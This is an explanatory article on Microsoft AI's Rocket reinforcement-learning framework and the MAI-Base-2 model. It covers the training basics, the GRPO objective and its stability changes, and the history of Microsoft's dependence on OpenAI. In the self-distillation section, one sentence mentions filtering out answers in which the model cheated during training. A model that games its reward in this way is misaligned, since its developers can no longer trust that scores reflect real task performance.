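# Microsoft's Rocket Reinforcement-Learning Framework and the MAI-Base-2 Model

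## What Rocket and MAI-Base-2 are

Rocket is software for training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft AI built it to run reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is adjusted to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. MAI-Base-2 is the model that Microsoft AI is now training with Rocket. Microsoft still uses OpenAI's models in Copilot and sells them to its cloud customers, but it has been trying to depend less on those models.

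Microsoft AI announced Rocket in a post on X on 23 November 2026. The news agency ANI summarised the announcement the next day in a report that Times of Oman published as *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models* (2026). According to the company, Rocket can keep a training run going for weeks or months across thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. It said that "small numerical mismatches and system inefficiencies compound" over runs that long, and Rocket is meant to contain them. The company also said it was training MAI-Base-2 without distillation from other companies' models. The model had recently passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark that combines several public and private reasoning tests. Microsoft expected it to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks.

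Microsoft AI is the organisation within Microsoft that develops the company's own models, and it uses MAI as their brand and prefix, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026). Its chief executive is Mustafa Suleyman. Its declared aim, according to Microsoft AI's keynote speech *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), is "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning state-of-the-art AI whose purpose is to serve people.

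### From tokens to a base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Rocket" may be a single token, while a rarer word like "hyperparameter" may split into "hyper", "param" and "eter". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over words like "a" and "located".

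The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, also called weights. The equation of a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Changing *a* tilts the line, and changing *b* moves it up or down. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters by small amounts until its probabilities improve.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text, and at each position the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. If the text reads "water boils at 100 degrees" and the model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.3, the software adjusts the parameters to raise that probability a little and lower those of the alternatives. Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems, described the pre-training of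 Microsoft AI's earlier model MAI-Thinking-1 as predicting the next word 30 trillion times, and called this the source of all the model's raw knowledge. The model picks up knowledge because it helps with prediction. For example, a model cannot reliably predict the word after "The capital of Australia is" unless its parameters connect Australia with Canberra.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. If a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may reply "Canberra". But even if it has learned the answer, it may just as well continue with "What is the capital of Austria?", because the web has many quizzes and the model has not been trained to answer questions.

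Post-training gives the model that habit, along with a good deal of skill. Lambert (2026), in the Cornell University lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, defined it as the techniques that make base models more useful for the tasks people have in mind, and named three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good answers, such as the quiz question followed by "Canberra". In preference training, people (or a model that stands in for them) compare two answers, and the software makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The third method is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as a sum with one right answer or code that must pass its tests.

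### Experts, and parameters that sit idle

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would be very slow and expensive if every token had to pass through all of them. MAI-Base-2 avoids this with a design called a mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. (The name can mislead. An expert need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise, such as chemistry or French.)

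MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has 512 experts, of which 8 are active at a time, according to the reference page *MAI-1*. It has about one trillion total parameters (all the numbers it stores) and 35 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token), or 3.5% of the total. That share is larger than 8 in 512, or 1.6%, because some parts of the network process every token.

MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion, a little under 3%, are active for each token. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, since any expert might be needed for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. That is far more than a single GPU can hold, so producing even one short answer requires many chips working together.

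### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might give a strong model a thousand mathematics problems, save its worked solutions, and train a new model to reproduce them. This is quicker than having the new model discover how to solve such problems itself. Microsoft AI objects to distilling other laboratories' models. Its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that a model trained this way stays tied to the design choices of the model it imitates and struggles to adapt to new situations.

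The November wording of the promise, which rules out distillation "from third-party models", is more exact than the "zero distillation" Suleyman wrote of in Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* in June 2026. Microsoft did use distillation to make MAI-Thinking-1, with its own models as the teachers. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft fine-tuned copies of its base model into specialists and then distilled the specialists into a single student.

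### One turn of the reinforcement-learning loop

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Reinforcement learning needs only a task and a way to score attempts at it, so a model can learn from solutions that no person wrote down. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that in modern systems, one part generates attempts and another, the learner, updates the model. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, because it works as a rule for choosing the next token, and they call each attempt a rollout.

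Take the question "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408. One turn of a simple version of the loop goes like this:

1. The generating machines, which hold a copy of the current weights, run the model on the question four times. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the four rollouts differ. One ends in 408 and the others in 398, 418 and 488.
2. A checker compares each result with the correct one. It gives the first rollout a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0.
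3. The learner compares each score with the group's average, 0.25. The correct rollout lies 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The learner changes the weights so that the tokens of the correct rollout become more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, in proportion to these differences.
4. The learner sends the new weights to the generating machines, which replace their old copy and start on the next question.

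If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the average would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from this question. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time, so a developer has to keep finding harder ones as the model improves.

A real system works on many questions at once, and a rollout can be far longer than one that solves a sum. In a programming task, it may involve opening files, editing them, running tests, and fixing what broke. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an openly available training system that runs each such session in isolation from the others. Microsoft AI grades its own coding tasks with real test suites, which take the place of the checker in the example.

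The hand-over between the two parts of the system is harder than the four steps suggest. Snowflake's *Arctic RL* describes a training step, seen from the outside, as a short sequence in which the system generates rollouts, scores them, computes the probabilities of their tokens and updates the weights. Running that sequence takes separate generating and training software, each spread over many GPUs, and a transfer of weights between them. For a model the size of MAI-Base-2, the weights run to terabytes. The learner also has to compute the probability of each token in a rollout itself, and its results should exactly match those of the generating software. Often they do not, even when both use the same weights, and Zhong and colleagues found that such small disagreements can by themselves make training collapse.

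The loop then repeats for thousands of turns in a long run. Microsoft AI calls a run in which scores keep rising a "climb". Its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), described the improvement as log-linear, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the total training by the same factor. If going from 1,000 turns to 2,000 adds three points to a test score, the next three points take another 2,000 turns, and the three after that another 4,000. A developer who wants to keep making such gains soon needs runs that last for weeks or months, and Microsoft AI built Rocket to support them.

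### Two confusions in the press reports

MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a figure that Microsoft AI published in October and that also appears in Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. The news agency ANI rounded this to three trillion, but both figures refer to the same model. ANI also wrote the name as "MAI Base 2", and other reports have "MAI-2 Base".

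The other confusion is about what Rocket did. The summary at the head of Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* has Rocket powering MAI Base 2, and the model surpassing Claude Opus 4.8. A reader could easily conclude that Rocket produced the base model and that the base model beat Claude. Both conclusions are wrong. Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in September 2026, by next-token prediction. Rocket takes that finished model as its starting point and trains it further. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft as a whole, kept the two apart in his own post about the announcement, where he listed "FLOPs-efficient pretraining (MAI Base 2)" and "long RL climbs (Rocket)" as separate items. (FLOPs are arithmetic operations, the usual measure of computing work.)

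From the first iteration of the loop onwards, the weights are no longer those of the base model, though press reports still use its name. Microsoft compared a version partway through reinforcement learning with Claude Opus 4.8. The forecast about GPT-5.6 Sol makes sense only if the model was still being trained, because a finished base model's score would not change.

Microsoft has also made claims about the base model itself, separate from the Claude result. On 15 October Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the pre-trained model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. His November claim was more modest. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, says he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's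 evaluation set and placed the model "in the same ballpark" as its OpenAI counterpart. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. OpenAI put GPT-4, its 2023 model, at about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8.

Those numbers measure prediction, which pre-training improves, while the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 is about solving problems, which the climb is supposed to improve. A good base model makes a successful climb more likely but does not guarantee one.

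### From June to November 2026

- **2 June:** Microsoft AI launches seven models of its own at Microsoft's Build conference and sets out how it trained MAI-Thinking-1.
- **12 August:** Microsoft opens MAI-Thinking-1 to the public as a preview on Foundry, its platform for developers.
- **August and September:** Microsoft AI pre-trains MAI-Base-2 in 38 days.
- **15 October:** Microsoft AI (2026) announces the finished base model in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*.
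- **17 November:** Microsoft brings out a further batch of its own models, as Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reported. The company's own post is Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).
- **22 November:** Suleyman publishes the log-perplexity figure for the base model.
- **23 November:** Microsoft AI announces Rocket and says that the model in training has passed Claude Opus 4.8.

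## Before June 2026: Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI and its first models of its own

In 2019 Microsoft struggled to train a copy of BERT-large, a language model Google had published the year before. It had 340 million parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in MAI-Base-2. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described the problem to Nadella and Bill Gates in a June 2019 email that later became a court exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). Microsoft had Google's design, but training still took about six months because the company's infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and called the email a very good explanation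 of why he wanted to go ahead.

### The deals of 2019 to 2023

Less than six weeks later, on 22 July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing but thought that building a product would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as the "preferred partner" for selling it.

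In September 2020 Microsoft licensed GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The agreement, which Microsoft (2020) described as exclusive, gave the company the right to use the technology itself in its own products. The licence was exclusive only in a limited sense, because OpenAI (2020) kept selling access to GPT-3 through its API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back.

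Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). With the 2023 investment, Microsoft (2023) committed to deploying OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products, and Azure remained OpenAI's only cloud provider.

Nadella had seen the danger of relying on OpenAI by April 2022, when he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM bought the operating system for its first PC from Microsoft, which later outgrew it.) The email became public in May 2026, when Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He told the court that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. The company could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams did not get enough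 computing power.

### Limits on what Microsoft could build

By the time Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, the contract also restricted the models the company could build. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, reported that it barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. It also capped the computing power, counted in FLOPs, that Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer at the cap has to halve one to double the other.

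Press accounts differ on what the AGI ban covered. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a ban only on building AGI with OpenAI's research. The broader version fits better with the terms Microsoft published in October 2025, when the ban ended. One clause allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with third parties, and a separate clause deals with the use of OpenAI's intellectual property. The first clause would have changed little if the old ban had covered only OpenAI's research.

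Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also let OpenAI's board cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder, the two companies widened this clause in 2023 to include "Sufficient AGI", which the board could declare once OpenAI's AI was capable of earning investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, even if it had not yet earned them. Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion, and Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. Microsoft therefore risked losing access to new OpenAI models just as they became most valuable, while the same contract kept it from preparing a replacement.

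### Starting from other companies' models

Microsoft still planned to rely on OpenAI's models when it created Microsoft AI. Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, told employees on 19 March 2024 that the new organisation would work on Copilot, other consumer products and research, and promised that Microsoft would keep building products on top of OpenAI's models.

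The hiring gave Microsoft people who knew how to train large models. Suleyman and his chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, came from the AI startup Inflection. Simonyan had earlier worked on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by reinforcement learning. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, said in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* that it understood Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and obtained a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The CMA decided that it could review the arrangement as a merger, but did not expect it to reduce competition substantially.

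Microsoft made its earlier Phi models by distilling OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, so they were little evidence that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI.

MAI-DS-R1 was Microsoft AI's modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download R1's weights, but the model would not answer many questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as Chinese governance. According to its *MAI-DS-R1 data summary card*, Microsoft AI began training on its own data for the project in March 2025. It used about 350,000 multilingual examples written in-house and 110,000 examples about safety and refusals from an open dataset.

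Microsoft AI's *MAI-DS-R1*, the description published with the model, reports a test on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about blocked topics. The modified model answered 99.3% of them. (The summary has "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked".) That matched R1-1776, a similar adaptation by the company Perplexity, though Microsoft AI rated its own model's answers more satisfactory. On general knowledge and reasoning, MAI-DS-R1 did about as well as the original R1. Microsoft AI had changed what the model would discuss without damaging its abilities. This was useful practice in post-training, but DeepSeek had done the pre-training, which was most of the work of making the model capable.

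### MAI-1-preview

In the same month, Day (2025), in *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's*, reported that Microsoft had more ambitious models of its own. Microsoft AI opened one of them, MAI-1-preview, to public testing on 28 August 2025 on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025) called it the organisation's first foundation model "trained end-to-end". Microsoft AI pre-trained and post-trained the model, a mixture of experts, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

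Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, compared this with the more than 100,000 such chips that xAI had used for its Grok model. Suleyman said that MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight" because its data had been carefully selected to avoid wasting computation on tokens that taught the model little. The number of chips is only a rough guide to the cost because it doesn't account for how long they ran.

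Microsoft also claimed that MAI-1-preview and a speech model launched with it performed at the level of the world's best. In early LMArena results for text, however, MAI-1-preview ranked 13th, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2025). That was respectable for a first attempt on limited hardware, but it gave Microsoft little reason to drop OpenAI. Microsoft AI planned to use the model for only some text tasks in Copilot and to keep using partners' models and open ones.

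Two weeks later Suleyman told staff that the preview models had come from a "tiny cluster" of GPUs, according to APH Networks' *Microsoft Wants to Be 'Self-Sufficient' In AI, Plans to Expand Computing Power*. Microsoft was going to spend much more on chips for its own training.

### Claude in Copilot

Microsoft was also adding a second outside supplier, Anthropic. On 24 September 2025 it announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, would offer Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 alongside OpenAI's models. The Claude models came first to Researcher, a tool for longer research tasks, and to Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had offered Claude in its programming assistant since late 2024.

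ITPro's *Satya Nadella says "our multi-model approach goes beyond choice"* reported that Microsoft added Claude to give customers more flexibility. Microsoft had licensed OpenAI's models and ran them on Azure, but Lamanna (2025), in *Expanding model choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, told customers that the Anthropic models ran outside Microsoft-managed environments and under Anthropic's own terms of service. An administrator at the customer's organisation had to switch them on. Adding Claude made Microsoft less dependent on any one laboratory but did not improve its ability to train models itself.

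### How the contract came apart

OpenAI was looking for other suppliers too. In January, Microsoft (2025) had announced that it was giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to provide the capacity before turning to anyone else. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2030, and Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API.

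A much larger revision followed on 28 October, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The terms that Microsoft (2025) published gave it about 27% of the new company, a stake worth some $135 billion. Several of them bear directly on MAI-Base-2:

- Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with partners other than OpenAI.
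- If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would have to stay under a computing threshold. Microsoft described the threshold as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.
- Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and would include models made after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

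OpenAI's board could thus no longer decide alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep its access to new models even if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

Nine days later Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft was now free to pursue superintelligence itself while still working closely with OpenAI. He expected the company to take several years to get fully onto that path.

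Microsoft's licence was still exclusive early in 2026, and Microsoft and OpenAI affirmed this in a joint statement when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. On 27 April 2026 the two companies amended their agreement again. Under the terms Microsoft published, it keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally ship first on Azure. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion, and no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI.

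PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains that OpenAI can now grant other companies rights like Microsoft's. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google.

Microsoft gained the freedom to build large models six months before this amendment, though *Microsoft strikes out on its own* dates the company's change of course from the amendment itself. Microsoft AI launched MAI-Thinking-1 only five weeks after the April change, and it could hardly have trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch in that time. The April change made Microsoft's own models more valuable to it, because if Amazon can sell the same OpenAI models, Microsoft needs something else to set its products apart.

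### Why train its own?

Suleyman argued mainly for self-sufficiency, telling Albergotti that a company as large as Microsoft had to have the expertise to create the strongest models itself. At the September 2025 staff meeting he wanted it to be "self-sufficient in AI, if we choose to". That condition left Microsoft free to buy other companies' models when they were better or cheaper, even if it had a good model of its own. By November he was putting it more strongly. Briefly's *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI* quotes him as saying that Microsoft had to train frontier models "of all scales with our own data and compute".

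Outside observers put more weight on cost. Albergotti pointed out that Microsoft was also designing its own AI chips, and that models built for those chips would probably run more efficiently. When MAI-Thinking-1 came out, The Stack expected Microsoft to save money by moving its own products and some of its customers onto its own models and chips. Microsoft promised results as good as or better than those of other frontier models at a quarter to half the price, though this was its own estimate. The Stack also read the launch as a declaration that Microsoft would not replace its dependence on OpenAI with a similar dependence on Anthropic.

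Bargaining power is harder to document because the companies negotiate in private. *Open and shut*, the law firm Macfarlanes' account of a British inquiry into the partnership, reports that the regulator concluded the January 2025 changes made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, and so might weaken Microsoft's ability to use its supply of computing to pressure OpenAI. OpenAI then signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google during 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. A good model of its own would give Microsoft back some of that leverage, because Microsoft could credibly threaten to buy less from OpenAI.

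The Stack also gave a legal motive. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated copies of their books. Microsoft could offer business customers a model trained on "clean and appropriately licenced data", with less risk of such claims. Some risk remains, because the training data for MAI-Thinking-1 also included publicly available web pages and code from GitHub, which may still be under copyright.

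## June 2026: how Microsoft taught a model to reason by reinforcement learning

MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It has about one trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The technical report Microsoft AI published with it in June 2026 is the fullest public account of the kind of training Rocket now runs on MAI-Base-2.

The training started from MAI-Base-1, a base model that had not been trained on reasoning written by other AI models. To get it to reason at first, Microsoft AI gave it a short script, borrowed from DeepSeek, in which an assistant thinks about a user's question before answering. The model continued the script, mostly badly, and Microsoft AI applied reinforcement learning to these continuations.

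### The training objective

The method is a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. As in the 17 × 24 example earlier, the learner compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. The result is the answer's advantage:

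> *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If six of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to success on hard questions, and Microsoft AI keeps this step.

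Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong turn that the model later corrected.

The learner also has to allow for changes in the weights since the model wrote the answer. Microsoft AI sends new weights to the generating machines after every five updates, and it discards any rollout whose weights are more than 40 updates old. For each token, the learner computes a ratio:

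> *r*ᵢₜ = (token's probability under the current weights) ÷ (its probability under the weights that generated it)

This is importance sampling, which lets the learner use data from slightly older weights. The standard objective, with the token-by-token averaging that Microsoft AI uses, is:

> *J* = (1/*N*) Σ min( *r*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ , clip(*r*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ )

The sum runs over every token *t* of every answer *i* in the batch, and *N* is the number of those tokens. "Clip" replaces any ratio outside the two bounds with the nearer bound. The learner adjusts the weights to increase *J*.

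Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it. If the token belongs to a right answer, the learner raises its probability, but *J* stops growing once the probability reaches 0.12. If the token belongs to a wrong answer, the learner stops lowering its probability at 0.08. These limits keep the model from changing too much in response to a single batch.

In the original GRPO, the learner averaged over the tokens of each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted for a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Dividing by the total number of tokens across all answers gives every token equal weight. Microsoft AI took this change from earlier research and added two changes of its own.

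### Two changes to keep training stable

During reinforcement learning, a model can become so confident that it gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves nothing to compare within a group of its answers. It can also become so uncertain that its output is random. Entropy measures where a model is between these extremes. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the model spreads probability over more tokens.

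The upper limit on *r* strongly affects entropy because it mainly constrains unlikely tokens. A probability of 0.9 can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, so a limit of 2.5 doesn't affect it, while a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.025. Raising the limit lets the probability of unusual but successful choices increase further.

Microsoft AI found that a fixed upper limit needed careful tuning, so it made the limit adjustable. The lower limit stays at 1 − ε, and the upper one is 1/(1 − ε) + *k*, where *k* stays between 0 and 2.5. In its main climbs ε was 0.6, so the lower limit was 0.4 and the upper one could range from 2.5 to 5. After each update the software estimates the model's entropy and compares it with a target of 0.3, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%. It raises *k* by 0.25 if the entropy is too low and lowers *k* by 0.25 if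 the entropy is too high. Microsoft AI found that the usual alternative, adding an entropy bonus to the objective, worked less well.

The other change deals with a gap in the standard limits. They deliberately do not apply when the learner is correcting a move in the wrong direction, for example when a token in a wrong answer has become more likely since the model generated it, so that the learner is free to undo the mistake. But the strength of the correction grows with *r*. If such a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, *r* is 100, and the token affects the weights a hundred times as strongly as one whose probability has not changed. Microsoft AI traced some catastrophic spikes in the size of its updates to these cases.

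It therefore added an outer limit of 50 that applies to every token. A token whose ratio exceeds 50 simply drops out of the update. With both changes and the settings above, the contribution of a single token is:

> min( clip(*r*, 0, 50) *A* , clip(*r*, 0.4, 2.5 + *k*) *A* )

### Which questions and which answers

Most of the computing in a large run goes into generating answers, so the choice of questions matters. Microsoft AI first has the model answer each question 16 times. If between 5% and 80% of the answers are right, which in practice means 1 to 12 of the 16, the system generates a full group of 128. It then keeps the group only if between 10% and 80% of those are right.

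Microsoft AI says it uses the second check because the model learns little from nearly unanimous groups. The check also limits the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1, if only one answer in 128 were right, perhaps by luck, its advantage would be about +11. When at least 10% of the answers are right, no advantage exceeds +3.

When generating text, the software picks each token from the likeliest ones that together make up 97% of the probability and excludes the rest. At first, the learner counted the excluded tokens when it computed probabilities, and training could collapse within a few steps. Microsoft AI now saves the list of excluded tokens and has the learner exclude them too.

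The reward itself has three parts:

> *R* = *R*(task) + 0.5 × *R*(language) − 0.25 × *R*(length)

The task reward differs between climbs. The language reward starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every non-English word in the model's reasoning. As answers got longer, the model had begun to mix words from other languages into its reasoning, which tended to coincide with larger mismatches between the generating software and the learner.

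The length penalty is proportional to the question's pass rate (the share of the model's attempts that are correct) multiplied by the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. An answer half the maximum length gets a penalty of 0.1 on a question the model solves 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time. This discourages rambling on easy questions while allowing long attempts at hard ones.

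The maximum answer length started at 8,000 tokens and doubled in stages to 128,000. Starting low saved computation because the model rarely needed longer answers early in training. Microsoft AI dropped the length penalty at the last stage.

### Log-linear climbs

Microsoft AI designed all this for long runs because improvement was log-linear, so each gain of the same size took many more steps (updates of the weights) than the last. If each doubling of steps adds 5 points, going from 500 steps to 4,000 adds 15 points, and the next 5 points take another 4,000 steps. Each step in Microsoft AI's runs used up to 12,000 answers, so those last 5 points could require 48 million answers, not counting those the filters threw away.

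The report plots three such curves. Two come from the climb on science and mathematics and track scores on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition, and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The third shows the climb on coding, measured on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Microsoft AI says the climbs lasted "many thousands of steps". A separate plot of entropy covers 800 steps of one climb.

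A log-linear climb cannot go on forever, because no score can pass 100%. The curve for science and mathematics also covers more than one run. A more detailed plot marks the points where Microsoft AI restarted the climb and uses different colors for different base models, so some of the overall improvement may have come from better pre-training. Zheng calls the two kinds of break "soft resets" and "base upgrades", and found the same pattern in the training of BFS-Prover-V2, a much smaller theorem-proving project that Zheng worked on.

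### Restarting with self-distillation

The soft resets use self-distillation. Microsoft AI collects answers that the model wrote during a climb and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model to reproduce them. The fine-tuned copy then continues the climb.

Microsoft AI first needed this because climbs sometimes collapsed. The generating software and the learner computed slightly different numbers, and these differences built up until scores suddenly dropped. Restoring a copy saved just before the drop often did not help, because the weights had been damaged many steps earlier. But the model's answers from before the collapse were still good, so a fresh copy could learn from them without inheriting the damaged weights. Collapses became less frequent as Microsoft AI improved its software.

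The same procedure moves a climb's progress to a newer base model, and it allowed Microsoft AI to replace the original script with a normal chat format. It also lets the developers remove answers in which the model cheated.

Microsoft AI tested several ways of doing it:

- About a million answers were enough to match the model that wrote them. Using many more brought little benefit and risked narrowing the new model's range of answers, which would leave it less to explore when reinforcement learning resumed.
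- Answers from several late points in the climb worked better than answers from the final point alone, probably because they were more varied. Answers from very early in the climb did harm.
- For a fixed number of tokens, more questions worked better than more answers to each question.
- Answers that ended in a wrong result were about as useful as right ones. Microsoft AI had plenty of right ones and used only those.

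During this fine-tuning, Microsoft AI also used an unusually high rate of dropout, randomly zeroing 15% of the values passing between the model's layers, which kept the entropy up. It pushed much harder than usual for even use of the experts, because reinforcement learning on a narrow set of subjects tends to overload some of them. A strong push toward balance during reinforcement learning itself had interfered with learning.

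### The climb on science and mathematics

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with this recipe so that its teams could work in parallel. The longest training run covered mathematics, science and competitive programming.

For this training, Microsoft AI needed many questions whose answers a computer could check. It extracted them from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competition archives, and bought others. The collection has more than five million questions, 58.5% of them in mathematics. Language models did much of the sorting, such as matching an exercise at the end of a chapter to its solution at the back of the book. They also rewrote proofs and most multiple-choice questions to have a single checkable answer, since a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice question without understanding it.

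Wrong answer keys in a collection like this would reward the model for mistakes. To find them, Microsoft AI had four models of different strengths attempt each question several times. When the strongest model rarely reached the official answer, a judge model compared that answer with the strongest model's most common answer, without being told which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, Microsoft AI discarded the question.

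During training, the system set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the answer key, using either mathematical software or an AI judge. For the 160,000 programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests.

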